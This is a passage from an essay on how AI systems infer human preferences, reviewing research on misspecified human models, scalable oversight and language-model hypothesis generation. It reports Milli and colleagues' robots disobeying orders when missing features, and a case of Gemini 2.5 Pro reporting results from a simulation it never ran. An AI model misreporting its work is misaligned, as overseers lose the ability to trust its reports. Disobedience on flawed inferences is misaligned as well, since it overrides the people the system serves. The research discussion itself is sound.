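Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for an observer that picks the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log-likelihood ratio of the person's real policy to the assumed one, averaged over choices the real policy generates. For example, if D is true, the divergence of B from D is zero on days when Tom is in and about 1.8 on last-biscuit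 days when he is out.

Their first result applies whenever people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed choices, and however small a divergence from the observer's model we allow, there is a possible person who stays within that divergence in every situation but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

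In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer infers from her choice whether she likes low or high numbers. She is Boltzmann-rational except that, if she likes low numbers, she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, she still hardly ever picks from it, so her policy is almost identical to the one the observer assumes. But if she does pick 1, the observer will wrongly conclude that she likes high numbers. In the proof, Hong and her colleagues choose the quirk to match data the observer already has, so an observer would have to be very unlucky to run into such a case. They also consider such a case unlikely in practice.

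Their second result is more encouraging. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the real policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one, then under a certain condition

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

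The right side averages the divergence over the situations $s$ that the person encounters, so halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards. The condition is *strong log-concavity*, and $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the parameters change. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, once chocolate is rewarding enough that a person prefers it to vanilla, making it more rewarding must not make them switch back. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three gridworld that violates this condition, because going up from the centre is best when the unknown reward is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

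The guarantee can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the *discount factor*, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. One of their gridworlds has five actions and a top reward of 3. If the observer there assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's real factor is 0.97, the upper limit on the divergence is 500. By comparison, even B's opposite prediction about Maya on Tom's day off gives a divergence of only 1.8.

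The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. In gridworlds, simulated walkers underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, or gave too little weight to the future. In the game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. For this game the researchers also recorded ten people playing, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these people, then gradually mixed its behaviour into the observer's model of a near-perfect player. As the model came to resemble the human players, the error in the inferred position fell, and no small modelling error caused a large mistake. But in every test the observer had to infer only a single number, and the true value was always within the range it searched.

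### Which mistakes do the standard models tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider every possible reward function instead of a family with a few parameters. Let $f$ be the human model that the observer assumes and $g$ the real link between wants and behaviour. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers some reward function $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is *robust* to misspecification with $g$ if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, and that the observer would infer a reward function equivalent to the true one if $f$ were correct.

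"Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions agree on which policies are best or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate worked out what misspecification the three most common human models tolerate under each definition. Two are the faultless chooser and the Boltzmann-rational person. The third, *maximum causal entropy*, describes someone who gets a bonus for keeping her behaviour random, and so avoids plans that a single slip would ruin. She might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with tight connections.

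| Assumed human model | Tolerated if only the best policies must match | Tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann-rational | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless here because it only rescales the scores. The Boltzmann model's tolerance in the middle column is wide, but it doesn't cover people with serious biases. For example, the naive discounter values the café more but enters the doughnut shop 94% of the time, so the best action isn't the one she takes most often.

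None of the three models tolerates even a slight error about how the person discounts the future or where her actions lead. Suppose that the observer thinks an office raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning. It can add 900 points for winning and subtract 100 for losing without changing any of its predictions, because these average out to zero:

$$0.10 \times 900 - 0.90 \times 100 = 0$$

If the chance is really 11%, the same scores make each ticket worth 10 extra points, and larger scores would make the error larger. The data give the observer no reason to prefer the reward function without these additions.

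Assuming the wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. If the observer assumes a factor $\gamma$, it can give each situation $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is *potential shaping*, and it leaves behaviour unchanged if the assumed factor is correct. But if Maya's real factor is $\gamma'$, the addition leaves an error of $(\gamma - \gamma')\Phi(s')$. With an assumed factor of 0.90, a real factor of 0.91 and a $\Phi$ of 1,000 for the kitchen, the observer's reward function penalises every visit to the kitchen by 10 points.

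Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies identically and 1 means one is the exact negative of the other. They prove that with any error in the discount factor or in where actions lead, however small, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be within any given distance below 0.5 of the true one.

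This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that small errors in discounting did little damage, but the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assumed that only one set of reward parameters fits the data best, which rules out the raffle scores and $\Phi$. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds, and that reward functions with similar parameters can still favour very different behaviour. These are fair criticisms of the theory. But their worst cases include reward functions that hardly any designer would consider, such as one with enormous scores that happen to cancel. Together, the results suggest that a short, well-chosen list of possible wants protects an observer against small errors in the human model, provided the person's real wants are on the list.

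Skalse and Abate also show that, for any continuous human model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward function into nearly its opposite. If Maya takes a biscuit 50.1% of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points can make a slight liking look like a slight dislike. But the proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, and Skalse and Abate accept that such people are probably rare.

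More realistic human models, including those learned from data, reduce these errors but do not remove them. Skalse and Abate recommend evaluating inferred reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence. They did not analyse hyperbolic discounters, but they expect other models to have similar weaknesses.

### When something people care about is missing

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the effect of leaving out a consideration altogether. In its model, a person who sometimes makes mistakes gives a robot an order at each step. The robot can use the orders so far to infer how much weight she gives to various features of the outcome, then do what seems best for her, even if that means disobeying. If its assumptions are right, an ideal robot of this kind does better on average than one that obeys blindly, unless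 the person never makes mistakes, in which case the two do equally well.

The result depends on the assistant having the right list of features. Suppose two biscuits are left, and the assistant considers only how many Maya eats. She asks for one. No weight on that feature can make one the best number, because two is better if she likes biscuits and none is better if she doesn't. The assistant would therefore treat her order as a mistake and bring her two or none. If it also considered whether a biscuit was left for Tom, the order would make sense. With a weight of 1 for each biscuit Maya eats and 2 for leaving Tom one, bringing her one biscuit scores 3, while bringing two or none scores 2.

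Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than a blindly obedient one. This suggests that designers should err toward including too many features rather than too few. A robot that used the weights that made the orders most probable was also unaffected by a wrong assumption about how rational the person was, much as the Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong $\beta$.

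They also proposed a way to detect when the robot's list of features is incomplete. This kind of robot follows a person's first order whenever some set of feature weights would make that order the best one. With a complete list, it should therefore obey nearly every first order. If it would disobey many of them, a feature is probably missing, and the robot should defer to the person more.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that a system which optimises only some of the relevant features can, under certain assumptions, produce arbitrarily bad outcomes. They also cite work from the same year by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about which options a person was choosing from can be catastrophic.

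### Noticing that nothing fits

Milli and colleagues' warning sign requires a person to give orders. Andreea Bobu and colleagues developed a more general one for robots that learn from demonstrations or from people pushing their arms to correct them. If someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, but the robot only has hypotheses about how high she wants it to carry a cup, it may interpret the push as a preference about height and change the wrong thing. Keeping several hypotheses open doesn't prevent this, because they are all about height.

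In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains what the person did. The robot uses this estimate, which they call *situational confidence*, to decide how to learn from the demonstration or push. They demonstrated the method on a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom.

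In Maya's case, this could work through the rationality parameter $\beta$. During Tom's holiday, B fits her choices best when $\beta$ is zero, which makes taking and leaving the biscuit equally likely. B then makes the same predictions as A, but the assistant no longer has to conclude that she is indifferent to biscuits. It can keep its earlier view of what she wants, learn nothing from these six afternoons, and ask her what is going on.

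This avoids the worst of the error, but it has limits. A low $\beta$ could also mean that Maya is distracted. It doesn't show what is missing, so somebody (or perhaps the system itself) still has to think of Tom. The warning also comes late, because B explained the first 20 afternoons very well. The assistant would have been confident on every day that it gave Tom's biscuit away.

### A broader model can stand in for the true one

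An observer may not need the exact truth on its list if the list includes a more general candidate that can reproduce it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out when such a candidate is enough. They consider people who rate an AI system's behaviour without fully understanding it. In a 2017 experiment they cite, for instance, people watching a video sometimes gave a simulated robot hand positive feedback for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

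In this model, the true value of what the AI did is a weighted sum of the features it really had. The person's rating applies the same weights to the features she *believes* it had. If the system knows both sets of features, it can try to work out the weights from the ratings. The *ambiguity* is any difference in true value that the ratings cannot determine.

Suppose a programmer cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether code works. She rates four pieces of code, one of which works but has a security flaw that she misses. A system that assumed she had noticed the flaw would infer that she doesn't mind security flaws. If the system instead accounts for her mistake, her ratings give it no information about such flaws, so even a reward function that favours them remains possible. If she then rates a fifth piece, identical to the flawed one except that she notices the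 flaw, the difference between those two ratings gives the weight she puts on security flaws. The system can therefore learn what she wants even though she still misses the first flaw.

Nobody knows a person's beliefs in this much detail, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. For a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a set of weights $v$, let $\Lambda(v)$ be the true value of everything the AI might do, and $\mathcal{E}(v)$ the ratings the person would give. A broader model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ *covers* $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every $v$ that $\mathcal{M}$ allows, it allows some $\hat v$ with

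$$\widehat{\Lambda}(\hat v) = \Lambda(v) \quad\text{and}\quad \widehat{\mathcal{E}}(\hat v) = \mathcal{E}(v)$$

The two models can describe the person in completely different terms, as long as the broader model can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. Lang and Forré prove that if the broader model has no ambiguity, any weights in it that reproduce the ratings also give the correct values. But the broader model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one.

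They illustrate this drawback with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The AI should press when the hand is on the button. The person rating it looks from below, so she can see whether the hand and button are to the left or right but not which row they are in. She cares only about whether they are in the same square, adjacent squares or diagonal squares. One covering model tracks all 16 arrangements but gives the same reward to any two that match when the grid is rotated or reflected. This leaves no ambiguity, so the AI can infer exactly what she wants. A still broader model gives each arrangement its own reward, so it could reward pressing beside the button in the top row and penalise it equally in the bottom row. She can't tell the rows apart, so the two cancel in every rating she gives, and no amount of feedback would rule this out.

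For real AI systems, Lang and Forré suggest using a large model's internal representations as the features. They cite evidence that a simple weighted sum can extract many human concepts from these representations. To represent what the person believes, developers could show the model only what she saw, instruct it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. The developers would then learn weights that predict her ratings from these representations, and apply the same weights to the full model's representation of what the AI did. Lang and Forré don't test this proposal, and they call simulating the person's beliefs its most speculative part.

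Covering also deals only with mistaken beliefs. It makes the normative assumption that, once we know what a person believed, her ratings reflect what she wants. If the broader model also allowed every possible bias, it would include Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account, in which the person wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. The broader model would then cover everyone, but its ambiguity would never disappear.

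The kitchen assistant could also use a broader candidate, such as "Maya leaves the last biscuit for someone in particular". If she has ten colleagues, this includes D and nine similar candidates. If we initially make the broad candidate as likely as B and divide its probability equally among the ten, D starts out a tenth as likely as B. The first 20 afternoons favour D by 9 to 1, so D is still slightly less likely than B, at 0.9 to 1. This caution is reasonable because, if each colleague is away one day in ten, independently of the others, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them would, by luck alone, match Maya's record as well as Tom does. But if Tom is then away for a single last-biscuit afternoon and Maya takes the biscuit, D becomes about 8 times as likely as B.

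## Can a system generate its own candidates?

The kitchen assistant overlooked Tom because nobody had put him on its list. A language model that read the same record alongside the office diary might have suggested him. In several recent systems, a language model proposes hypotheses about a person in ordinary sentences. The system scores each one against what the person does, then drops or rewrites the ones that score badly.

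Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, apply this loop to chatbot users who choose between several answers to each message. The system keeps five hypotheses about what a user wants, such as short practical answers or cautious wording. After each choice, a language model revises the hypotheses. For each one, it then scores the available answers as a user of that kind would, and the Boltzmann formula turns the scores into a probability for the answer the user really chose. The system multiplies the hypothesis's weight by this probability:

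$$w_t^{(k)} \propto w_{t-1}^{(k)}\; \hat P\big(a_t \mid x_t, C_t, h_t^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(k)}$ is hypothesis $k$ at turn $t$, $w_t^{(k)}$ is its weight, and $a_t$ is the answer the user chose from the options $C_t$ for message $x_t$. When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, the system replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. It then merges any that are nearly identical and fills the empty places with hypotheses about something the others don't cover.

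Shen and colleagues tested such a system on 50 people from PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and on 50 simulated users. After 20 turns, the system predicted 61% of the real users' choices and 38% of the simulated users' choices. The best alternative, which kept a running summary of each user's preferences, predicted 54% and 30%. The system skipped about half of the turns with real users because they revealed little about lasting preferences. When the researchers made it learn from every turn, its accuracy fell to 51%.

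Other systems differ in how they revise their proposals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' kitchen assistant writes six complete profiles of a user's tastes at every turn, refining the likely ones and dropping the unlikely ones. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) adds a verifier that checks each hypothesis before the system uses it. Even after many sessions with a user, the verifier rejected about a quarter of first proposals, often because they were too specific or had little support. After revision, it accepted 95%.

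### Planning in reverse

*Inverse planning* explains an action by inferring the desires and beliefs that would have led someone to plan it. Evans and colleagues used it to explain the actions of people walking to lunch, but had to write every hypothesis by hand. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) give much of that work to a language model, which generates the hypotheses and estimates how likely each action would be if each hypothesis were true. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule.

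In one test, a simulated person is choosing between a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. From the first room she can see that the Chinese restaurant is open. She walks on until she can see that the Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. This suggests she likes Japanese food best and Chinese second best. The combined method assigned this explanation a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o assigned it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. In a variant where the Japanese restaurant was open and she still turned back, the combined method correctly assigned the same explanation a probability of only 0.3%.

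GPT-4o wrote the 20 hypotheses that all the methods received, so the result is evidence for testing hypotheses one at a time, but doesn't show how well a language model generates them. Gelpí and colleagues also used MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment. On questions about what the person was looking for, their combined method scored 67.5%, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for humans. The improvement came mostly from questions in which the person's beliefs change during the search, where GPT-4 alone scored 2.7% and the combined method 80.4%. When the person had a false belief, the combined method scored only 46.6%, about 20 points below an older method with a hand-built planner.

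In a more open-ended test, Carol is planning a surprise party and watches what her colleague Alice eats. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but in three of the four scenes she eats something else because she is ill or has little choice. The combined method gave a probability of 37% to the two hypotheses that match Alice's tastes. Asked directly, the language model gave them 5%, and gave 62% to a liking for plain or comfort food. This is a single invented story, but it illustrates the purpose of the separate steps, which is to keep the Thai food hypothesis from losing probability when Alice eats somewhere that doesn't serve Thai food.

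### Adding what the model lacks

Gelpí and colleagues still decided in advance which kinds of mental state to consider. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate that decision too. Their system starts with the smallest model that could answer a question about someone, and considers only the most recent moment. A language model suggests a few possible values for each part of the model, discards the implausible ones and estimates the probabilities that connect the rest. The system then gives the model $M$ a score for how well it answers the question $q$ from the observations $X$:

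$$U(M, q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha\,|M|$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer, which is high when several answers are about equally likely. $|M|$ is the number of mental variables in the model, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each one. If the score is too low, AutoToM tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another person's mind, and keeps whichever addition raises the score most. If none of them raises it enough, AutoToM also includes the previous moment and tries again.

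In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. Does she think they are fresh? Her decision to use them suggests that she does, but AutoToM's first model left out her actions and gave an answer with only moderate confidence.

Across five benchmarks, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on. When the researchers chose the models' structure by hand, the score rose only to 82.7%. On MMToM-QA, AutoToM scored 75.5%. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) have since reached 95.0% with the same language model by recording which events each character could have known about. In a separate test in which objects moved while a character wasn't looking, keeping these records raised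 accuracy about the character's beliefs from 22% to 99%.

These scores don't show that AutoToM would have generated the hypothesis about Tom. Kavya's question comes with two possible answers, so the system only has to choose between them. AutoToM could in principle have generated the hypothesis, because a language model can put any sentence into the "goal" variable, including "save the biscuit for Tom". But Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or fails to identify a relevant variable.

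AutoToM also searches for a better model only when its current inference is uncertain. It would keep searching while the norm and Maya's shyness were equally likely. But when Maya declined the biscuit with Tom in the office, the assistant became almost certain that she was following a norm, and a system with AutoToM's rule would have stopped there. Entropy measures how uncertain the inference is, and it can be low even when the model lacks the right explanation. A safer rule would also check how well the model predicts the person's behavior, and resume the search when its predictions fail.

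### Compressing choices into principles

Researchers have used a similar loop to explain whole datasets of preferences. *Constitutional AI*, a training method from Anthropic, starts with a list of written principles (a constitution) and trains a chatbot to follow them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with people's choices between pairs of answers and looks for the principles that best explain them. If $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows the constitution $c$, the aim is to find

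$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c\,:\,|c| \le n} \;\mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big)$$

where $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed. A language model looks at individual choices and proposes principles that would explain them. The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group at random, and tests each against the dataset by asking whether it favours the answer the person chose, favours the other one, or doesn't apply. It keeps the principles that do best.

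The proposed principles are this algorithm's weak point, because it filters them but never rewrites them. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many were too narrow. One favoured whichever answer engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Henneking and Beger changed the instructions to ask for more general principles and kept the most typical principle in each group instead of a random one. They also tried a version that first grouped similar comparisons and then proposed principles from several at once.

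The original algorithm's constitution recovered 92% of the choices in artificial data, where each preferred answer followed one of five known principles, and the improved versions recovered 93–94%. On 500 real comparisons, all three versions recovered about 61%. A constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, recovered 57%, only about 20 fewer choices.

### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

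Suppose the kitchen assistant has extracted three principles from past decisions in the office: give people food they like, don't waste food, and don't put people under pressure. With one biscuit left, the principles about taste and waste favour handing it to Maya, and the one about pressure favours leaving it on the plate. Different methods of following this same constitution can give different answers. Maya gets the biscuit if the majority of principles wins, but not if the one about pressure takes priority. A language model that reads the list might produce either answer, or treat one biscuit as too small to count as waste.

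*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. It divides the work into three roles. The *discoverer* proposes the principles. The *annotator* decides whether each principle applies and, if so, which of two answers it favours. The *executor* turns the constitution into a final choice. In earlier work the executor was usually a language model that read the principles and picked an answer, so nobody could see how it resolved conflicts.

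The researchers ran six language models on each of three datasets: PRISM; AlpacaEval, which is about following instructions; and Chatbot Arena, which collects choices from the public. They averaged the results over the 18 combinations. They compared the language model executor with a majority vote, a priority rule that follows the most accurate principle that applies, and two kinds of decision tree trained on the votes. They also tested a refined discovery method that discards poor principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using cases where they succeeded and failed. The table shows *reconstruction accuracy*, the share of people's choices on new comparisons that each executor predicted correctly (guessing would score 50%).

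| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Combination of many trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of comparisons. These figures imply that both were right on about 49% of comparisons and both were wrong on about 24%. On the remaining 27% or so, the prediction depended on how the executor applied the principles. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78.4%.

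With the original principles, the language model may have outperformed the majority vote because it can fill gaps in the principles with its own standards for a good answer. A majority vote can use only what the principles contain. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that some of the accuracy comes from the executor rather than the constitution. The refined principles nearly closed the gap, which supports their argument.

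Decision trees are easy to inspect, but they are badly suited to weighing many considerations at once. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree which exactly reproduces a majority vote among $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points. For 29 principles that is 16,384, whereas a priority rule needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to resemble a priority rule, even if people weigh all the principles together.

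The wording of a principle doesn't fully determine which answer it favours either. When two different language models agreed that a principle applied, they also agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time for the original principles and 73% for the refined ones. A single model that judged the same cases twice agreed with itself 81% of the time. Models do interpret the same words differently, as Clifford and colleagues conclude. But about 70% of the disagreement would remain if everyone used the same model, so vague principles and random variation seem to be the larger problem.

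An accuracy near 65% is also hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the choices are. The datasets combine choices from many people, who may want different things, and no single constitution can match the choices of two people who pick opposite answers from the same pair. Such disagreement limits the accuracy a constitution can reach, but it doesn't make the constitution a better description of any one person.

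### Letting people correct the account

An account in plain words has the advantage that the person it describes can read it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran two experiments to test whether people's corrections improve such accounts. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films.

Their method represents each option as 4,096 numbers produced by a language model. A person's 20 choices can't determine a separate weight for each number, so the method first has a language model write reasons for choosing various options and condense them into ten dimensions. These included privacy and respect for tradition for the dilemmas, and emotional depth and suspense for the films. The method then finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best matches each dimension, and estimates only ten weights per person.

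About a third of the participants in each experiment only made choices. For them, the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random combinations of the numbers did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. After each choice, the other participants also saw three statements about what that choice suggested they liked. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The table compares models that used the ten dimensions with and without these corrections.

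| Type of correction | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference for summary, dilemmas | Preference for summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The preference columns come from a six-point scale on which positive numbers favour the summary from the corrected model. People preferred that summary in every case, including the one where the corrections did not improve predictions (the fall of 0.7 points could easily be chance). Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

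People's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it predicts what they will do, though the summary might still describe what they want. Someone who removes "likes action films" from her summary and then picks another action film may be correcting a habit she regrets, or may prefer a flattering picture of herself. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The comparison between approval and accuracy is also imperfect, because people saw summaries made with settings fixed in advance, while the researchers calculated the accuracy figures with settings chosen afterwards.

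Corrections may also fail to remove everything they should. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, a simulated user's interest in classic African literature was marked as something the system must not remember. The system stopped assuming that interest but kept a hypothesis, drawn from the same message, that the user liked discussing postcolonial literature.

### Candidates suggested by the data

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A strict Bayesian therefore has to list every hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and can't add more later. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, depart from this rule in a version of Twenty Questions, in which a language model has to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. Nobody can list every animal with a probability, so the model proposes new ones during the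 game. After each answer, the system adds the new proposals to its current list and removes any animals that don't fit all the answers so far. Filbry and colleagues call this a necessary deviation from Bayesian updating, since otherwise the model could never consider an animal missing from its first list.

Late additions do little harm in this game because each answer is close to a plain fact about the animal. People's choices are noisier, so an explanation invented afterwards can fit them by luck. Maya took the last biscuit on one of ten afternoons. Suppose a language model searches the diary for anything unusual about that day, such as an absent colleague, a late delivery or rain. If each detail has a one in ten chance of occurring on any given day and has nothing to do with Maya, the chance that it occurred on exactly that afternoon and none of the other nine is

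$$0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.039$$

Among 100 such details, we should expect about four to match her behaviour perfectly. Each would give a hypothesis that beats the norm by 9 to 1, just as the hypothesis about Tom did.

Old data can support a new hypothesis. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit counted as evidence for general relativity although astronomers had known about it for decades. But the new hypothesis has to start with the probability it would have deserved before anyone saw the data, as when we divided a broad candidate's probability among Maya's ten colleagues. If we divide that probability among 100 details instead, any detail that matches is still much less likely than the norm, at odds of 0.09 to 1. When a language model names Tom, nobody knows how many possibilities to divide by, because the model doesn't list the ones it passed over.

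The simplest solution is to score a new hypothesis only on behaviour that comes after it. On Tom's next day off, Maya will probably leave the last biscuit if she is following the norm and Tom is irrelevant, or take it if she has been saving it for him. Either result would favour the matching explanation by 9 to 1. The assistant loses the evidence from the first 20 afternoons and has to wait for Tom to be away, but it no longer has to account for how the hypothesis arose.

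HyperTrace doesn't take this precaution. It revises its hypotheses to fit the latest choice and then scores them on that same choice. It also gives a rewritten hypothesis the weight of the one it replaced. Shen and colleagues use the weights to rank explanations, which is reasonable, but we shouldn't read a weight of 0.8 as an 80% probability. The accuracy figures they report don't have this problem, because the system had to predict each choice before seeing it.

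Giving every candidate the same starting weight also favors whichever type the model proposes most often. If it proposes three kinds of shark and one kind of eagle, sharks start with 75% of the probability. Merging similar hypotheses, as HyperTrace does, reduces this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

### What moves into the proposing model

A system that generates its own candidates doesn't need a programmer to have thought of Tom, but its language model must propose him and be able to read the diary. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which the system could then entrench. A model trained on many stories about quiet, shy office workers may propose five versions of shyness for Maya and nothing about a colleague's late break. A second language model may not fill the gap, because different models have made similar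 mistakes about social norms.

The language model often supplies the human model as well, because it estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Such estimates can be inconsistent. When Filbry and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the tests for nearly every model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who isn't a Democrat would. The two newer models they tested were mostly consistent within one conversation. Gelpí and colleagues' full method uses a separate request for each hypothesis, so it may have this problem.

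Language models have become much better at the arithmetic of Bayesian updating. Filbry and colleagues asked models to classify fictional proteins, giving them a fixed list of candidates and all the probabilities they needed. The models updated badly without step-by-step reasoning, but the best one matched an ideal Bayesian when it used such reasoning. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from a simulation it had never run and assigned 85% to a candidate whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came very close to the right answer. The weak points are therefore likely to be the candidates and the estimates used in the calculation.

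Evidence can correct some of the model's starting assumptions. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to guess a user's tastes before the user has made any choices. On three of seven datasets, starting from this guess was no more accurate than starting with no information once a single choice had been observed. On three others, the guess still gave an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points. A bad guess about how much someone minds a long journey should likewise matter less as she makes more journeys.

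Watching Maya choose from the plate more times will not correct a wrong guess about whether she is shy or considerate, because both explanations predict the same choices. A language model could easily write either "She is too shy to take what she wants" or "She would rather leave it for someone else." If it proposes only one, it makes the normative assumption through its wording. Showing Maya both would at least let her object.

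## Are lists of preferences and norms the right way to represent what people value?

Suppose the assistant shows Maya both sentences and she says neither describes her. She isn't shy, and she has no rule about last biscuits. She tries to be considerate, so when she looks at the plate she thinks about who hasn't had one yet. A programmer could add this as another candidate, but some researchers argue that more candidates won't help if each is only a set of scores and rules, because such lists leave out much of what people value.

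### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues set out this argument in detail in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). A preference only ranks two options. It can show that Maya would rather leave the last biscuit than take it, but not why, and we need to know why to predict what she would do in other situations. If she is being considerate, she will probably also leave the last free desk by the window for a colleague, but if she just dislikes stale biscuits, she may not.

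On this view, people construct their preferences from values such as health, humour and honesty, often at the moment of choosing. These values are *thick* concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling Maya "considerate" describes how she behaves and also praises it, whereas calling an option "preferable" only ranks it above others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by each value separately. She then *commensurates* the values, that is, works out how to trade them off in this situation, and finally acts on the result. Maya's enjoyment favours taking the biscuit and her consideration favours leaving it, but she might balance the two differently at her own birthday party.

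A weighted sum of values is a simple version of this. It treats each value as a feature we can read off an option, like journey time. But to decide whether an action is helpful, we have to infer what the other person is trying to do, then judge whether the action brings them closer to it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distrust fixed lists of biases, because a list can always omit an important one. They would rather derive people's errors from *resource rationality*, the principle that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. They suggest that this approach may succeed where a preference for simplicity fails, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Resource rationality would probably rule out the theory that Maya reliably pursues the opposite of what she wants, since a lack of time or attention wouldn't make her so consistently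 wrong. But it is also a normative assumption, and it doesn't settle whether she is shy, because avoiding awkward moments could be a sensible shortcut or a habit she would like to lose.

### Values without a common scale

Sometimes the second stage fails. In an example from the paper, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function gives each option a single number, and for any two options exactly one of these is true:

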